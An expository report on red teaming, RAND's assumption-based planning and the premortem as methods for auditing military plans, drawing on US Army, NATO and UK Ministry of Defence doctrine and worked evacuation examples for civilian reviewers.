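# Red teaming and assumption-based planning as tools for auditing military plans

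## Military plans, red teams and the reviewer's task

Assumption-based planning and red teaming are structured methods for finding the weak points of a plan before anyone carries it out. Researchers at RAND, an American institute that does much of its work for the US government, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Several institutions have developed red teaming methods, including the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas and the UK Ministry of Defence, whose red teaming handbook is in its third edition. Related techniques include the premortem, in which reviewers imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. All of these methods start from a finished or half-finished plan, so a reader needs to know roughly what a military plan looks like and how a headquarters produces one.

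### What a plan contains

A military plan sets out how a commander intends to use forces to achieve a result. In NATO's current planning manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), a plan connects ends (the objectives), ways (the actions that should achieve them) and means (the resources those actions need). Many faults are gaps between these three. For example, an objective may have no action leading to it, or there may be no unit to perform an action.

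American military plans and orders follow a five-paragraph format. The first paragraph, "situation", covers the area, the enemy, friendly forces and, in a plan, the assumptions. The second, "mission", states in a sentence or two who will do what, when, where and why. The third, "execution", is the core and sets out the commander's intent, the concept of operations and the tasks of each subordinate unit. The fourth covers administration and logistics, including fuel, ammunition, transport and medical care. The fifth covers who commands whom and how they communicate. Annexes contain the detail and are usually far longer than the body.

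Many plans also contain branches and decision points. A branch is an alternative prepared in case events take a different turn, and a decision point is a moment when the commander expects to have to choose. Both are worth a reviewer's attention because they show where the planners already suspect they could be wrong.

A military plan prepares for something that may happen, whereas an order directs units to act. NATO staffs plan both for possible crises and in response to crises that have begun.

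### From higher orders to an order

Jeffery Marshall, a retired brigadier general who had worked on plans at US European Command, discusses assumptions in *The Joker Is Wild* (2011). His example, the evacuation of civilians from a country that is becoming dangerous, also shows how a staff gets from a directive to an order.

Planning begins when a higher headquarters issues a directive. The commander who receives it frames the problem with the staff and gives initial guidance. In the evacuation, the directive might be to bring out all American citizens and certain other foreigners and to keep the US embassy secure.

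The next step is mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the directive requires. They identify the stated and implied tasks, the limits on what the force may do, the facts, the assumptions and the risks, and make a first estimate of the forces needed. Marshall's key tasks include securing the embassy, collecting evacuees at designated points, running a safe haven for them and moving them on from there. No one has proposed a solution yet, but a mistake at this stage is serious because every later step starts from the results.

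The staff then develops courses of action, which are alternative ways of carrying out the mission, such as flying people out of the capital's airport or taking them by road to a port and onto ships. The staff wargames each one move by move, with someone playing the enemy, and then compares them and their risks. The commander chooses one, often with changes. The staff writes the full plan only after this choice, starting with a short concept of operations and working up to detailed requirements for forces and supplies. The plan is turned into an order when it is time to carry it out.

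The American process for joint planning, meaning planning that involves more than one armed service, has nearly the same steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page lists Joint Publication 5-0 as the keystone document for joint planning. The services also have their own versions. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 5-0, Planning* (2025), its first separate publication on planning, contains a process derived from the joint one.

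Doctrine, the official written guidance on how forces plan and fight, does not bind a commander absolutely. Since January 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff have described joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount. A departure from doctrine is therefore a reason to ask the commander a question, and the commander may have a good answer. Planning also continues after the document is finished. NATO describes commanders and staffs revising plans as circumstances change, so a reviewer always sees a plan at one point in its development. If that point is late in the process, the text may barely mention the courses of action that were rejected.

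### Facts and assumptions

During mission analysis the staff sorts what it believes into facts and assumptions. The edition of Joint Publication 5-0 that Marshall quotes defines a fact as information known to be true, such as the verified position of a unit. *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a primer for planners in Small Wars Journal, adds that staffs should write facts in the present tense and leave out any that contribute nothing to the discussion. One of its examples is that the United States has a status of forces agreement (an agreement on the legal position of American troops) with a certain country. Another is that an adversary's military doctrine includes a concept for using weapons of mass destruction early in a conflict. This establishes only that the concept exists, so a planner who needs to claim that the adversary would act on it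 has to list that claim as an assumption.

Joint Publication 5-0 defines an assumption as "a supposition about the current situation or future course of events" that planners treat as true while they lack the facts. The assumption must also be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue".

The most important requirement for an assumption is that it be essential, meaning that planning cannot continue without it. Suppose a staff does not know whether a neighbouring state will open its airspace. It cannot choose routes, calculate fuel or count the aircraft it needs without an answer, so it may assume that permission will come and continue planning while it tries to find out. If every sensible route avoids that airspace anyway, the assumption is unnecessary and the staff should remove it. Each assumption adds a way for the plan to fail even if it is executed well. A staff may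 also be tempted to assume its problems away, for example by assuming more ships when it has too few. The requirement that assumptions be realistic should rule this out, but whether an assumption is realistic is usually more a matter of opinion than whether it is necessary.

Planners should also try to confirm or refute their assumptions before the order goes out. They may add the information they need for this to the commander's critical information requirements, the list of things a commander most needs to know in order to decide. Marshall thinks this leaves a gap, because commanders still make decisions on incomplete knowledge after the operation has begun. A staff that treats assumptions as part of planning may stop watching them just when they start to matter.

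Assumptions also pass down the chain of command. Subordinate commanders treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true unless they have proof to the contrary, although they should challenge any that look unrealistic. The rule is sensible, because a dozen headquarters could not coordinate if each made its own guess about the neighbour's airspace. However, a guess can seem slightly more certain at each level of command it passes through.

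Unwritten assumptions are the harder problem. Marshall's evacuation plan has a clear intent and a sensible list of tasks, but he still finds several hidden assumptions in it. These are that evacuees will be able to reach the collection points, that the safe haven will be available, that the number of other foreigners whom the United States has agreed to help will not overwhelm the transport, and that there will be enough aircraft and ships, with private companies making up any shortage of military ones. This last assumption may hold in a calm country but fail in a hostile one, where contractors may refuse to come. Here, "assumption" means any claim about the future on which a plan rests, whether or not it is written down. It also includes doubtful claims about the present, because the plan needs them to still be true when the force arrives.

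Marshall wrote in 2011 that neither Joint Publication 5-0 nor any other doctrinal publication gave a method for telling whether an assumption was valid, or how much depended on it. He proposed that staffs rate each assumption by colour on six scales, including how probable it is, how much the outcome changes if it is slightly wrong, and how much time remains to find out. An assumption that is almost certainly true or almost certainly false is probably not a proper assumption, and planners should restate or drop it. If small changes in an assumption would greatly affect the outcome, it should have a branch plan. This is one experienced planner's suggestion, supported by argument and illustration. RAND's method, which is older and more fully developed, starts in a similar way, by identifying which assumptions would force a significant change in the plan if they failed.

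### Three meanings of "red team"

Marshall advises planners to consult the command's red team when they cannot tell how much depends on an assumption. People use the term "red team" for three different activities.

The oldest form of red teaming is playing the enemy. In *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, written for Australia's defence science agency, Kardos and Dexter (2017) trace red teaming to the Cold War practice of taking "the red perspective", red being the colour for the other side. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), calls a group that does this a "red cell" and notes that people often confuse red cells with red teams. Members of a red cell adopt the viewpoint of an adversary or some other important party, draft that party's plans, predict its reactions and may play its part in a wargame.

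In computer security, a red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find out whether its defences would stop a real intruder. Even in that field, people use the term loosely. The Cyber Scheme, a British body concerned with security testing, produced a set of standard terms, the *Red Team Definition*, partly because clients order red team exercises without knowing whether they need one or a penetration test, which is a narrower search for technical weaknesses. They assume the red team exercise is better. AI developers have since adopted the term for attempts to make a model misbehave.

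The third activity is challenging a plan, which is what "red teaming" means here. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a red team as a group formed to subject an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. Its members need not play the enemy, and many of the problems they look for don't involve one, such as a harbour too shallow for the ships, an ally who has not yet agreed, or a timetable with no slack. A red cell works out how an opponent would beat the plan, while a red team in this third sense checks whether the planners' reasoning holds up, including their reasoning about how an opponent is likely to behave. The two overlap in practice, and Kardos and Dexter use "red teaming" as an umbrella term for both.

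Official guidance has given this third sense a firmer place over the past decade. The 2017 edition of Joint Publication 5-0 added a red team appendix (NDU Press, 2017). NATO has a similar practice called alternative analysis, which it based largely on an earlier British guide. The British have moved away from relying on formal red teams, which take time to assemble and often cost more than a project can spare. Their 2021 handbook is mainly about a "red team mindset", meaning quick techniques that people can apply to their own work every day. For complex problems, the UK Ministry of Defence keeps slower procedures that can take several hours and that it thinks are best done by a separate team. Red teaming in the sense used here therefore includes work by outsiders and by planners who deliberately step back from their own draft. Whether planners can step back far enough is an open question,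 though experiments provide some relevant evidence.

### Auditing a plan

To audit a plan is to find what it depends on, what it leaves out and what would make it fail, without writing a rival plan. A reviewer auditing the evacuation plan would identify the unwritten assumption that people can reach the collection points, note that the plan has no provision for those who cannot, and name an event that would turn this gap into a failure, such as roadblocks on the main route into the capital. The reviewer then gives the planners findings and questions, each tied to a particular passage, which they have to answer. They may have a good answer, for example that the staff considered the danger and accepted it, in which case the only fault is that nobody recorded the decision.

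This task is narrower than red teaming as the handbooks describe it. The UK Ministry of Defence's list of uses includes uncovering hidden biases, finding flaws in logic and stress-testing a plan, but also identifying different options. An auditor may ask why the staff dropped the sea route, or whether they ever considered one, but should stop short of designing it. Writing a rival plan requires the same knowledge of units, distances and supply as the original did, and its author soon has a stake in it. A rival plan also gives the staff something to attack in return, which shifts the argument from the first plan's faults to the second's.

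The restriction matters most for the lay reviewer, the focus of the rest of this report. A lay reviewer is a civilian who examines a plan without deep operational expertise, which is the knowledge of how forces move, fight and are supplied that people gain by planning or commanding operations. Such a reviewer may still bring legal training, political judgment, knowledge of the country in question or skill in analyzing arguments.

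Defence ministries already make some room for challenge from outside the planning staff. Modern Civil Service's *Skills wargaming and red teaming* (2023), a British government blog post, describes an office that gave the Defence Secretary independent advice and used wargames and red teaming to test strategies before the ministry put them into effect. The post links this work to the Chilcot Report (2016), in which the official inquiry into the Iraq war called for more challenge in decision-making to guard against groupthink. The UK handbook is meant to suit civilian and military readers equally, but that does not show that civilians who use the techniques find the faults that matter in an operational plan. A strategy paper for a minister is also easier for an outsider to assess than an order with forty pages on logistics.

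Any careful reader can find some of the evacuation's weak points, for example by asking how frightened families will cross a city. But a reviewer without a military background may not think to ask whether the ships can load that many people in the hours available, or may accept a poor answer. Reviewing is harder when an AI system has drafted the plan, as some military staffs have begun to allow, because there may be no human author to explain why a sentence is there. Can civilians without deep operational expertise use these techniques to find the serious weaknesses in plans that AI systems write? If they find only some, which kinds do they miss, and what help would they need to catch the rest?

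## Assumption-based planning, step by step

RAND's method grew out of doubts about forecasting. In the late 1980s the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, the headquarters that writes Army doctrine, was running a planning exercise called Army 21 to identify changes that the Army's operational concept, its general idea of how to fight, might need up to 30 years ahead. According to James Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which sets out the method in full, he and fellow RAND researcher Morlie Levin began work on a different approach to the exercise in 1987.

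Army 21's planners had gathered data on trends, extrapolated them, picked those that seemed important, built a "most likely" future world with a few variations, and planned for that. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND report whose title the book later reused, considered this reasonable as long as the most likely world had perhaps a 50 percent chance of coming about. No single world is that likely thirty years out. A company might accept the gamble, but they thought national security planners could not. *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* (Ben-Horin and Schwarz, 1988), also from RAND, raised doubts too. It proposed that the Army project its needs from current doctrine only 10 to 15 years ahead, and treat anything 30 to 40 years away as open speculation, comparing several visions of the future.

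A planner in 1990 could identify what the current plan assumed about the world of 2020, and ask which of those assumptions might fail, without knowing what that world would be like. Dewar and Levin (1992), in *Assumption-based planning for Army 21*, presented this approach as an alternative to extrapolating trends. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Army planners faced the same kind of uncertainty about the next few years as they had once faced about the next thirty. The method began to attract interest for medium-range and even short-range plans.

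Dewar (2002) says in the book's last chapter, *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, that assumption-based planning (ABP) is no use for planning from scratch. The method leaves out the world in which every assumption holds, which most plans describe in most detail. Dewar left it out deliberately, because thinking about that world tends to distract people from the uncertainties.

The 1993 report divides the method into five steps:

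1. Identify the important assumptions.
2. Identify which of them are vulnerable within the planning period.
3. Define signposts.
4. Define shaping actions.
5. Define hedging actions.

The last three steps depend on the first two but not much on each other, so planners can do those three in any order. A leader who only wants to know where a plan is weak may need just the first two.

### What counts as an assumption

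Dewar and colleagues call any assertion on which a plan rests an assumption, however well founded it is. One example is that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks. They treat this as an assumption because someone arrived at the number indirectly and it can change. A staff following American doctrine might well have listed the same number as a fact, so a reviewer using RAND's method has to read the list of facts as well as the list of assumptions. *A taxonomy of assumptions* (Dewar, 2002) later replaced "assertion" in the definition with "judgment or evaluation", which fits the tank example better.

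Explicit assumptions appear in the plan. Some are directed, meaning that a higher authority imposed them, such as the assumption that NATO will still exist in 15 years. Others are elected, meaning that the planners chose them, such as the assumption that no major nuclear exchange will take place. If a reviewer finds a problem with an elected assumption, the staff can drop it, but an objection to a directed one has to go to the headquarters that issued it.

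Implicit assumptions do not appear in the plan, either because nobody noticed them (unrecognized) or because the planners preferred not to write them down (suppressed). The planners behind the Army concept that RAND examined did not recognize their assumption that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. They also assumed that the country would still have a separate Army in 15 years. RAND classed this second assumption as suppressed; Army planners would understandably avoid discussing the Army's abolition in an Army document. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether an organization should state its suppressed assumptions openly, but they advise reviewing them from time to time, in private if necessary.

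Only assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan matter for the rest of the process. The 1993 report calls these "important" and admits that this is an unusual sense of the word. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside the forces of other nations and had spent a great deal of effort and money preparing to do so. The report does not count this as an important assumption, because the Army could fight alone in a particular case without changing its operations. By contrast, if American long-range weapons turned out not to work, the whole concept would be in trouble.

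In the 2002 book, Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing", meaning the assumptions on which the plan's success most depends. The new term is harder to misread, because a staff will say that nearly everything it has worked on is important, but can give a more definite answer when a reviewer asks whether the plan would have to change if an assumption were false.

### Finding the assumptions

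Plans rarely connect what they say about the world to what the force will do, so a reviewer has to work backwards from the actions to the assumptions behind them. The most useful sentences record a choice. Dewar and colleagues contrast a promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers with a decision to stress offensive operations. A reader learns almost nothing from the promise, because no army would promise the opposite. But an army that prefers attack to defence probably believes something about its likely wars that makes attack the better choice, and the reviewer has to work out what. The same reasoning applies to an operational plan. If a staff planning an evacuation has chosen the capital's airport over the port, it must believe that the runway will stay usable and that the host government will let the aircraft land.

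The plan itself is the best source for identifying its assumptions, but Dewar and colleagues also recommend speeches, articles and testimony about the plan, the studies that came before it, what people say in meetings, and above all conversations with the people who wrote it. Analysts need this wider evidence for implicit assumptions because the planners may deny having made them. To show that the Army's concept depended on effective long-range weapons, RAND's researchers had to point to the ways it relied on them, explain how it would suffer without them, and note that nobody had discussed what to do in that event.

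For Army 21, the researchers examined the September 1990 draft of a new operational concept, AirLand Battle-Future. They read the documents, drew out about two dozen assumptions and discussed them with the development team at Fort Leavenworth. The two sides agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. The report lists a sample of nine. The researchers later thought that only the implicit assumptions in this sample were arguably important by their own definition.

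This result is striking but small. The researchers made the judgement themselves, on a sample they had selected, and they do not say how many of the full 23 were important. The pattern is still plausible, because planners who have written an assumption down have usually thought about what happens if it is wrong, and may already have planned for that.

A later project for the Army made the search for assumptions more systematic. In 1995 a general on the Army staff asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for operations in the early 21st century, using only the first two steps. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed report in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* that the Army tended to use "will" both for what the world would be like and for what the Army would do in it. They therefore searched the documents electronically for "will", then found the remaining statements in sentences with words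 such as "can", "may", "must" and "therefore". The main pamphlet used "will" more than 470 times and "must" 93 times but "therefore" only five times, as the Army had written a great deal about the future and its own intentions but very little about how one led to the other.

The researchers then tried to supply the missing connections, a step they called "rationalizing" the plan. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) explain in a short summary that they added it because Force XXI was still incomplete. For each statement about the world they looked for an action that responded to it, and for each action they looked for a statement that justified it. Many pairs matched well. The more interesting material was what remained:

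- **Assumptions with no action.** The pamphlet predicted that operations other than war, such as peacekeeping, would need large numbers of people, but proposed nothing in response. Army planners confirmed that they had discussed the problem and not settled it. The prediction also sat awkwardly with the concept's broader aim of substituting information technology for people.
- **Actions with no assumption.** The pamphlet called for better measures against fratricide (fire that hits one's own side) without giving a reason. The researchers inferred two beliefs behind this: that friend and foe would be harder to tell apart on a thinly occupied battlefield, and that the public would tolerate fewer casualties from such mistakes. They added that Force XXI might itself be making the problem worse.

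An action without a stated reason is usually the better clue to an implicit assumption. A stated assumption with no action tied to it more often means that the planners haven't decided something yet, and until they do, nobody can tell how much of the plan depends on that assumption.

The search produced 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions. The researchers checked the implicit ones with the people who had written and maintained the concept, and the Army then sent the whole list to 36 of its planning offices, 30 of which replied. Many reviewers disagreed with one explicit assumption, that Asia would be the region requiring most attention. The pamphlet's writers said it came from one person's comment on a draft. Reviewers also rejected several implicit assumptions that the concept's authors had accepted, including that the Army could always force an enemy into battle. The planning offices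 proposed about three dozen more implicit assumptions, which nobody had yet checked with the authors.

This word search requires no military knowledge, and neither does much of the matching. A lay reviewer could list every "will" in a plan and mark the actions that lack a reason. It is harder to judge whether an action addresses an assumption, or whether a missing reason is too obvious to write down. The RAND team could consult the plan's authors on both.

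### Testing which assumptions could fail

Any assumption can fail given enough time, so the second step needs a time horizon, the furthest point the plan covers. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within that period would break it. Dewar and colleagues call such events elements of change. Each must be a change from today, be plausible within the period, and be relevant to the organization and its plans. They warn that the last condition is easy to apply too narrowly. They write that Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but saw it as a curiosity that had little to do with their trade.

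The hardest part here is to think about what could happen rather than what will. For decades the Army based its concept on the assumption that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy had overrun Europe, if the Europeans had asked the Americans to leave, or if American voters had demanded a withdrawal. It could also have failed because the threat disappeared, which is what happened, although planners would not have considered that the most likely of the four. A reviewer who kept only the most probable failure for each assumption would probably have crossed that possibility off.

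To collect elements of change for Army 21, the researchers used a version of the Delphi method, a RAND technique for gathering expert opinion in written rounds so that no one person dominates. They asked participants to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Participants had to guess the Army's roles and how it now fought, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. In the second round they saw everyone's questions and chose ten again, and in the third they ranked their questions and explained how each one related to the Army's concept. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. The exercise got around people's habit of extending current events, because participants had to imagine not knowing what those events were. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and worth worrying about.

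The researchers then used group discussion to match these changes to assumptions. They acknowledge that they had no systematic procedure for this and call it a "think hard" part of the method. They took four pairs forward, one of which paired the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective with the question of whether there had been substantial breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport.

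For this second step, Dewar and colleagues thought it "almost better" to use people from outside the organization. They considered knowledge of the organization crucial for finding its assumptions, but not for imagining what might make those assumptions fail. This is encouraging for lay reviewers, but they were reporting an impression from their own projects and had not compared outsiders with insiders. Their participants also weren't laypeople. All of them worked at RAND, almost half were serving Army officers on a fellowship there, and the rest included senior national security analysts.

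### Signposts

A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. It has to be clear, and also genuine, because an enemy may send false signals. The researchers found that technical assumptions were much easier to monitor than political ones. In a three-day workshop, participants explored a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the main keeper of international order, but they could not find any single event that would show the change had happened. Sending UN troops to one conflict, or even to several in a row, would be evidence of the change but would not be conclusive.

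The assumption about long-range weapons was easier to work with. Participants imagined a world in which the spread of new technology had made those weapons ineffective. The signposts were demonstrations of equipment that could defeat precision guidance or stealth, the delivery of such equipment to foreign forces, and its spread from one country to another. Participants could also use the usual delay between a demonstration and a working system to estimate roughly when the assumption would weaken. A war in which the weapons visibly failed was another signpost, but Dewar and colleagues thought it would come too late to rely on. They recalled the surprise that anti-tank weapons had caused in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and concluded that the Army should take some precautions at once.

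Planners also have to decide who will watch for each signpost. For foreign technology, this may well be an intelligence agency rather than the planning staff. In *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, a 2015 comparison of methods for engineering support contracts, Iley and Bil object that assumption-based planning has no explicit step for reviewing assumptions once planning has ended. Signposts partly answer this objection, but only for assumptions already identified as vulnerable, and only if someone has the job of watching. Iley and Bil also find no explicit step for identifying causes of failure. This criticism seems less fair, because the second step requires planners to record each distinct way an assumption could fail.

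### Shaping and hedging

A shaping action is meant to control whether an assumption fails. For long-range weapons, the main shaping action in Dewar and colleagues' report was to spend enough on research to keep the weapons effective. This included research on how an enemy might defeat precision guidance and stealth, and on how to overcome those defences. They concede that this may look obvious, but argue that the analysis added a link between one part of the research budget and the soundness of the Army's whole doctrine.

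Planners may also want an assumption to fail. After working through the world in which the Army had lost its leading role abroad, the workshop participants decided they preferred it to the present one and looked for actions that would help bring it about. They found few, because the Army controlled little in that world.

Hedging actions prepare for an assumption's failure whether or not anyone can prevent it. In a published example, rain may spoil a picnic. Nobody can stop the rain, but the hosts can clear a room indoors beforehand and decide who will carry what. Carrying the table inside is not a hedge, because it can wait until the rain starts.

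To find hedges, planners treat a plausible failure of an assumption as if it were certain, as in a premortem. Dewar and colleagues strongly recommend writing a vivid, detailed description of the world in which the assumption has failed. The planners then work out how the organization would respond in that world, and ask which parts of the response it would have to start today.

The report contains no specific hedges for the failure of long-range weapons, so this example illustrates how the fifth step might go. The Army's concept relied on these weapons to set up the conditions for decisive battles. If they no longer worked, an enemy would arrive at close range with most of its strength intact, and American units would have to fight it there with the artillery and armour they had. Retraining those units and rebuilding stocks of ordinary ammunition would take years. Possible hedges, which would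 not make the weapons any more likely to work, are therefore to keep some brigades practised in fighting without long-range support, keep an ammunition production line open, and hold a regular exercise in which the long-range weapons fail on the first day.

Hedging can also undermine shaping. When a person meets a wild animal, for example, the right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start is a hedge, and it may provoke the attack. In the illustration above, a well-publicized exercise about the failure of American missiles might encourage a rival to invest in defeating them.

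The report's closest example of a real hedge with a known result comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, whose planners used a related technique. Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, and the case for it depended on gas prices staying high. Its planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union that was free to sell cheap gas to Europe. Because of this possibility, Shell worked harder to reduce the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. This single success was chosen to illustrate the technique, so it does not show how often hedges are wasted.

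No organization has the resources to take every action its planners think of. To decide which ones to take now, planners estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning they will get, and how long the action takes to have an effect. An action can wait if warning will come early enough to act on, or if the organization could act quickly after the failure. Otherwise leaders should consider it now. In one of the report's examples, an assumption is safe for 25 years and the response to its failure takes eight, so nothing needs to happen for 17 years. Another assumption is safe for 20 years, but the response also takes 20, so work has to begin immediately.

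### What RAND's researchers say the method cannot do

The method's developers acknowledge that implicit assumptions "usually require detailed knowledge of an organization's operations or plans" to identify. This is the most serious difficulty for lay reviewers, because the Army 21 work suggests that implicit assumptions are also the ones most worth finding. Dewar's 2002 book offers a partial remedy. Planners can give an outsider a list of all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of and ask what is missing. Dewar reports that this has revealed some of the most critical implicit assumptions. The outsider no longer has to reconstruct the planners' thinking, but depends on them to have written most of it down.

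Nobody can know that a list of assumptions is complete. Dewar and colleagues expect the list to grow each time an organization repeats the process, so that the crucial assumptions will come up over the years. That is reasonable for a planning office that revises its work every year or two, but of little help to someone reviewing an operation that begins next week.

The method also considers failures one at a time. If a plan has *M* pairs of assumptions and ways they could fail, there are 2<sup>*M*</sup> − 1 combinations of failures. Four pairs give 15 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Dewar and colleagues therefore tell planners to examine the pairs separately, and to consider a combination only when someone can clearly show that it needs special attention. In Scenario Plus' *Book Review*, a generally admiring review of the 2002 book, the requirements engineer Ian Alexander objects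 that this approach is inadequate for complex safety-critical systems. He says engineers have long since dealt with the simple failures in these systems, and a serious accident now needs five or more causes.

In military plans, a more ordinary version of the same problem is that one event can break several assumptions together. If the country in the evacuation example turns hostile, the roads may close in the same week that private shipping companies refuse to come. The 1993 report begins to address this by noting that a single signpost can indicate trouble for more than one assumption. A reviewer could group the vulnerable assumptions by the events that would break them and look first at any event that would break several.

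Dewar and colleagues say that the method can be applied to any plan, but is more useful at higher levels of an organization and when the organization's goals are more uncertain. It may therefore suit most operational plans less well, because they are made at lower levels, look less far ahead, and have goals that a higher headquarters has already set. The plan should also be close to completion. When the researchers tried the method on a list of everything the Army would buy if it had unlimited money, they learned almost nothing, because nobody had yet had to choose between the items.

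Still, the logic also works for short-range plans. Dewar and colleagues illustrate it in the Force XXI report with a defensive battle plan that assumes the enemy will come by a particular route. The other routes are the vulnerabilities, and the places where scouts watch them are signposts. Obstacles that push the enemy towards the expected route are shaping actions, and contingency plans for the other routes are hedges. Dewar and colleagues think Army audiences understand the method quickly because tactical planners already reason this way. For the same reason, the method may add less to a tactical plan than to a strategic one.

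The 1993 report says that nothing done in the short term can "prove" the efficacy of a planning methodology, and that following one plan over time can't either, unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. It suggests asking instead whether planners find the method useful, and calls the method a success by that measure. This is a weak test, since people can find a procedure useful without making better plans.

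By 2002 Dewar could list applications in all four US military services, at least two foreign militaries and a range of businesses and public bodies. He reports that a typical application finds one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. He also writes that identifying the assumption about long-range weapons led the Army to revise its draft doctrine to stress the need to keep the American lead in them. He dates this discovery to 1987, but the 1993 report describes the analysis of a document from September 1990, so he may have been thinking of the year the project began. Even if his account is right, we cannot tell from the episode whether the revised doctrine would have served the Army better, because the assumption never failed and, according to Dewar, later became more secure.

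## The premortem and other techniques in the US Army and UK handbooks

In a premortem, reviewers imagine that the plan has failed and work back to the causes, so they can begin without the list of assumptions that assumption-based planning starts from. The premortem is probably the easiest to learn of the techniques in the US Army and UK handbooks. Most of the others take more preparation, and some require much more knowledge of the situation.

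### Klein's premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for project teams. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a meeting that goes as follows:

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down, silently and independently, every reason they can think of for the failure. They should include the reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
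4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. The rounds continue until the leader has recorded them all.
5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, people assume the plan has failed and explain why, rather than saying what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. Klein calls this "prospective hindsight." He believes that treating a failure as certain helps people identify its causes, and he cites a 1989 experiment as evidence.

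The second supposed mechanism is social. Someone who criticizes a plan in front of its author may look disloyal or obstructive, but in a premortem the leader has told everyone to explain the failure, so the person who finds the most damaging reason has done the exercise well. Klein doesn't say why the project manager reads first, but a manager who names a flaw first presumably makes it easier for everyone else to do the same.

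The two mechanisms can work separately. A person can imagine alone that a plan has failed, and a group can collect anonymous objections without imagining failure. Klein's own military example seems to depend mainly on the second mechanism, because team members already knew both the problem and its solution, and the exercise gave them a reason to speak. The team was adapting advanced algorithms for officers who plan air campaigns. One member, silent throughout a long opening meeting, said in the premortem that an algorithm would not easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run when people needed quick answers. The algorithm's developers had already written a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

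Klein writes that a premortem makes it safe for dissenters who know the undertaking well to speak up, but a lay reviewer usually has no such knowledge to hold back. A civilian working alone on a plan therefore benefits only from the first mechanism, and can imagine only the failures that he or she knows enough to imagine. The civilian could get more from a premortem by running one for the people who will have to carry out the plan. This also applies to AI-written plans, because the officers who assembled the planning packet may have doubts about it that they never wrote down.

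The US Army's version follows Klein closely. It appears in the *Red Teaming Handbook v7* from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the Army's red teaming school at Fort Leavenworth. The handbook limits the session to 30 minutes, and preferably 20, and adds rules for reading out the reasons. Participants should build on one another's ideas and accept wild ones, and nobody may pass judgement, even by rolling their eyes. Afterwards the staff decides which problems to address and who is responsible for each, and keeps the list to review as the plan develops.

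The UK Ministry of Defence uses the same name for a more analytical procedure. Reviewers assume the plan has failed and define what failure looks like. They identify the immediate causes, usually two to six, and trace each one back through its own causes until they reach an action or decision in the plan itself.

In the evacuation plan, for example, failure might mean that 300 people are still in the capital when the airport closes. The immediate cause is that buses did not reach two of the collection points. Roadblocks stopped them because they had set out two days after the violence began. They set out late because the plan sends no buses until the ambassador formally requests them. The planners can change that decision, so the chain of causes stops there.

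A chain like this gives planners something more definite to fix than a list of fears. However, the British procedure has no silent writing or reading in turn, so it does less to protect a junior officer with an unwelcome opinion. Reviewers can add a separate ministry rule that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and that the most senior people speak last.

### The British handbook

The preface to the ministry's handbook lists three parts. The first is a short introduction to terms and common errors of thinking, and the other two contain the techniques. One of these is for any person or team with a problem to solve, at any level of an organization, and the other is for organizations considering a formal red team, whether temporary or permanent.

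Both parts group their techniques by four phases of decision-making. Each quick technique is meant to correct a common error. For example, devil's advocacy is meant to correct overconfidence, and the assumptions check the misapplication of past experience.

| Phase | Quick techniques | Slower techniques for a formal red team |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice; issue redefinition | Quality of information check; assumptions review; stakeholder mapping |
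| Sense-making | What-if analysis; structured self-critique | Argument mapping; analysis of competing hypotheses |
| Decision-taking | High impact–low probability analysis; assumptions check; brainstorming; mindguarding (habits that protect a group from pressure to agree) | Cone of plausibility (a set of scenarios from best to worst); alternative futures analysis |
| Planning | Devil's advocacy; outside-in view | Premortem; red cell |

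This sequence suits a staff still working on a problem. A reviewer who receives a finished plan can ignore the sequence, because several techniques listed under the early phases also work well on a completed document.

The ministry illustrates each error with a historical case, and some of the history is wrong. The handbook names Jordan instead of Syria as Egypt's partner in the 1973 attack on Israel, and dates the attack on the World Trade Center to 9 September 2001. These mistakes do not affect the procedures, but the cases are better read as illustrations than as evidence that a particular bias caused a particular disaster.

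The ministry first sets requirements for the sponsor, the person who commissions a formal red team. The sponsor has to set the question, define the scope and, if necessary, give the team authority to do the work. The sponsor must also be prepared to act on the findings and make the wider organization willing to hear criticism. The ministry warns that an unscrupulous or uninformed sponsor may use a red team selectively, to do a "hatchet job" on a plan.

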